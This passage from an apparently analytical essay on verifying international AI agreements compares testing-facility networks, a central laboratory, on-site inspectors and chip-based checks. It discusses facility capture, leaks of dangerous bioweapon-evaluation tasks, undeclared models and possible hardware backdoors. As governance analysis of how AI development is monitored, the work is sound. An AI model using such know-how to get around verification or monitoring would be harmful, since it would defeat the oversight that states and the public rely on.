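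Each case would still be slow. MIRI's draft gives an accused state five days to explain itself. The testers in the British game about hidden abilities had 160 staff hours for the first phase, or a working week for four people, and a second facility and a referee could take as long again. In the meantime, the secretariat would need the power to halt a suspicious training run, as MIRI's draft allows its technical body to do with monitored runs.

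Other critics reject the nuclear comparison altogether. Krawec cites Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, who argue that nuclear non-proliferation is the wrong framework for governing AI, and two similar articles from 2023, one by Ian Stewart in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* and one from Chatham House, a British think tank. She writes that such critics usually point to general differences in the technology, in enforcement and in the role of states.

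AI differs from the technologies that nuclear and chemical treaties cover. Enriched uranium is hard to make, and it leaves particles on the walls for years. Someone can copy an AI model in minutes and carry it out on a small drive. The Alva Myrdal Centre adds that sarin has no civilian use, while the chips that train a dangerous model can also train a medical one, so finding the chips does not show that anyone is training a dangerous model.

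The usual reply to critics is to compare uranium with chips instead of models, since chips are also hard to make, easy to count and produced in a few factories. The comparison holds fairly well for compute audits. It doesn't help with model tests, because a facility can test only the model it receives, and a government may have a better one that it never declared. The critics are right about this, and no network could make up for it.

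Their case is weaker if they mean that the IAEA offers no lessons for AI. Krawec notes that several of the agency's tools do not depend on measuring radioactivity. Neither do the rules on second opinions, random draws and suspension. Those rules exist because governments may lie and laboratories may make mistakes, which would be equally true under an AI agreement.

States might still refuse to pay for all this. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) considers them less likely to accept costly verification for AI than for nuclear weapons because AI security ranks low among their priorities, though that could change as the risks become more pressing. Wasil notes that states founded the IAEA after atomic bombs had been used in war and the danger was plain, whereas experts still argue about whether and when advanced AI will threaten international security.

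The network could also spread the knowledge it was meant to control. Testing whether a model can help build a biological weapon requires writing down what such help would look like, and twelve facilities in ten countries would then hold those test tasks. The OPCW's laboratories accept a comparable danger, since their chemists sometimes have to make a banned chemical to identify it. But a leaked list of tasks would spread more easily than the few milligrams of nerve agent a chemist makes, because it can be copied without limit.

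The secretariat could share general methods with every facility but keep the most dangerous tasks to itself, bringing in cleared staff from two or three facilities as needed. An entry test would use harmless skills. Restricting the dangerous tasks this way would make capture easier, however. If only four facilities were cleared for biology, one of them was captured and the inspected state excluded one of the others, two-thirds of the possible pairs of remaining facilities would include the captured one. The restriction seems worthwhile for biology but perhaps not for hacking, where much of the knowledge is already public.

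Rivals may also refuse to accept one another's facilities. If the secretariat always paired an American facility with a Chinese one, both governments would be represented, but in a serious dispute each facility's report might simply support its own government. Facilities in third countries would then decide nearly every serious dispute, so a network with too few of them would do little to resolve disagreements.

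The UN board doubts that any one auditor would have everybody's trust, which is, if anything, a reason to have a network. A government would have to believe only that the draw was fair and that the other side had not captured many of the twelve facilities, which is easier than trusting all or even most of them. Even that would be a lot to ask of the United States and China, whose institutes have never taken a shared test.

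### Three alternatives

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) describes ten ways to detect forbidden training or hidden data centres and sorts them by how much cooperation they need from the suspected state. Satellites and spies need little or no permission, inspections need consent, and some checks need special rules for hardware. A laboratory network needs consent because somebody has to let its staff in or give them the records. A central laboratory and visiting inspectors need it too, so a secretariat would have to choose between these arrangements on other grounds.

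The Alva Myrdal Centre (2026) has also scored 31 arms control agreements on how strict their verification is. Its six measures include the inspectors' independence and the depth of their access, which are both useful for comparing the options for AI.

| | Network of approved facilities | One central laboratory | Inspectors working only on site | Checks built into chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time to start | Months for existing institutes, years for new ones | About six years, if the IAEA's rebuilding is a guide | Months, if trained staff are available | Two to five years of development, by one estimate |
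| Independent second opinion | Yes, from another country | Only from another team in the same building | Only if two countries send teams | None, unless outsiders examine the chips |
| Access to the model's abilities | Good, if the developer hands the model over | Good, if the developer hands the model over | Good, but on the developer's machines | None |
| Secrets that leave the developer | Models, when testing is off site | Every model tested | What inspectors remember | Signed readings |
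| Whom everyone must trust | Most of the facilities and the draw | The secretariat and the host country | The inspectors | The chip's designer and maker |

A central laboratory would be the easiest to guard, and several plans would also have it build AI. The *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* would allow very high-risk AI only inside a joint international laboratory, with a separate agency to monitor compliance. Wasil describes similar ideas from Ian Hogarth, chair of Britain's AI institute, who imagined a secure "Island", and from Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who supported a "CERN for AI", named after the European physics laboratory. He points out that such a plan requires states to find and stop forbidden projects everywhere else. That work would require audits and tests, and staff who built the permitted models would be poor judges of rival models.

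Inspectors who work only on site would expose the fewest secrets and may be the best choice for re-running declared computing, but the secretariat might need thousands of them. MIRI's draft covers any cluster with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, equipment worth about $500,000 in 2025. American nuclear regulators keep two resident inspectors at every commercial power plant. At that rate, 2,000 declared sites, a hypothetical but plausible number, would need 4,000 inspectors. A pair who spent years at one company's data centre might also become too friendly with their hosts. Scher and colleagues would reduce the number of inspectors needed by moving chips into fewer buildings and relying on cameras and sensors.

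Uppsala University's *Who Watches?*, a study of 99 compliance mechanisms from 1959 to 2015, suggests how visiting inspectors and a network could divide the work. States that inspect each other tend to look closely at single items, while international inspectors get access to wider areas. American and Chinese inspectors could therefore watch the largest training runs, which both countries would insist on seeing for themselves, and the secretariat could send the network's teams everywhere else.

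Checks built into chips would need far fewer people, because the chips would report what kind of work they were doing, but they are also the least certain option. Scher and colleagues expect well-protected versions to take two to five years to develop, with weaker ones available in months. The UN Scientific Advisory Board reports estimates ranging from two years and tens of millions of dollars to impossible. Research can narrow that range before any negotiation starts, and Harack and colleagues argue that this early work would reduce the cost and security risk of later agreements.

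Even if the chips worked, states would have to believe that the manufacturer had not built in a backdoor. The UN board recommends that several countries audit the hardware and software together. An agreement that relied on chips to avoid the need for trusted facilities would therefore still need some trusted facilities to examine the chips.
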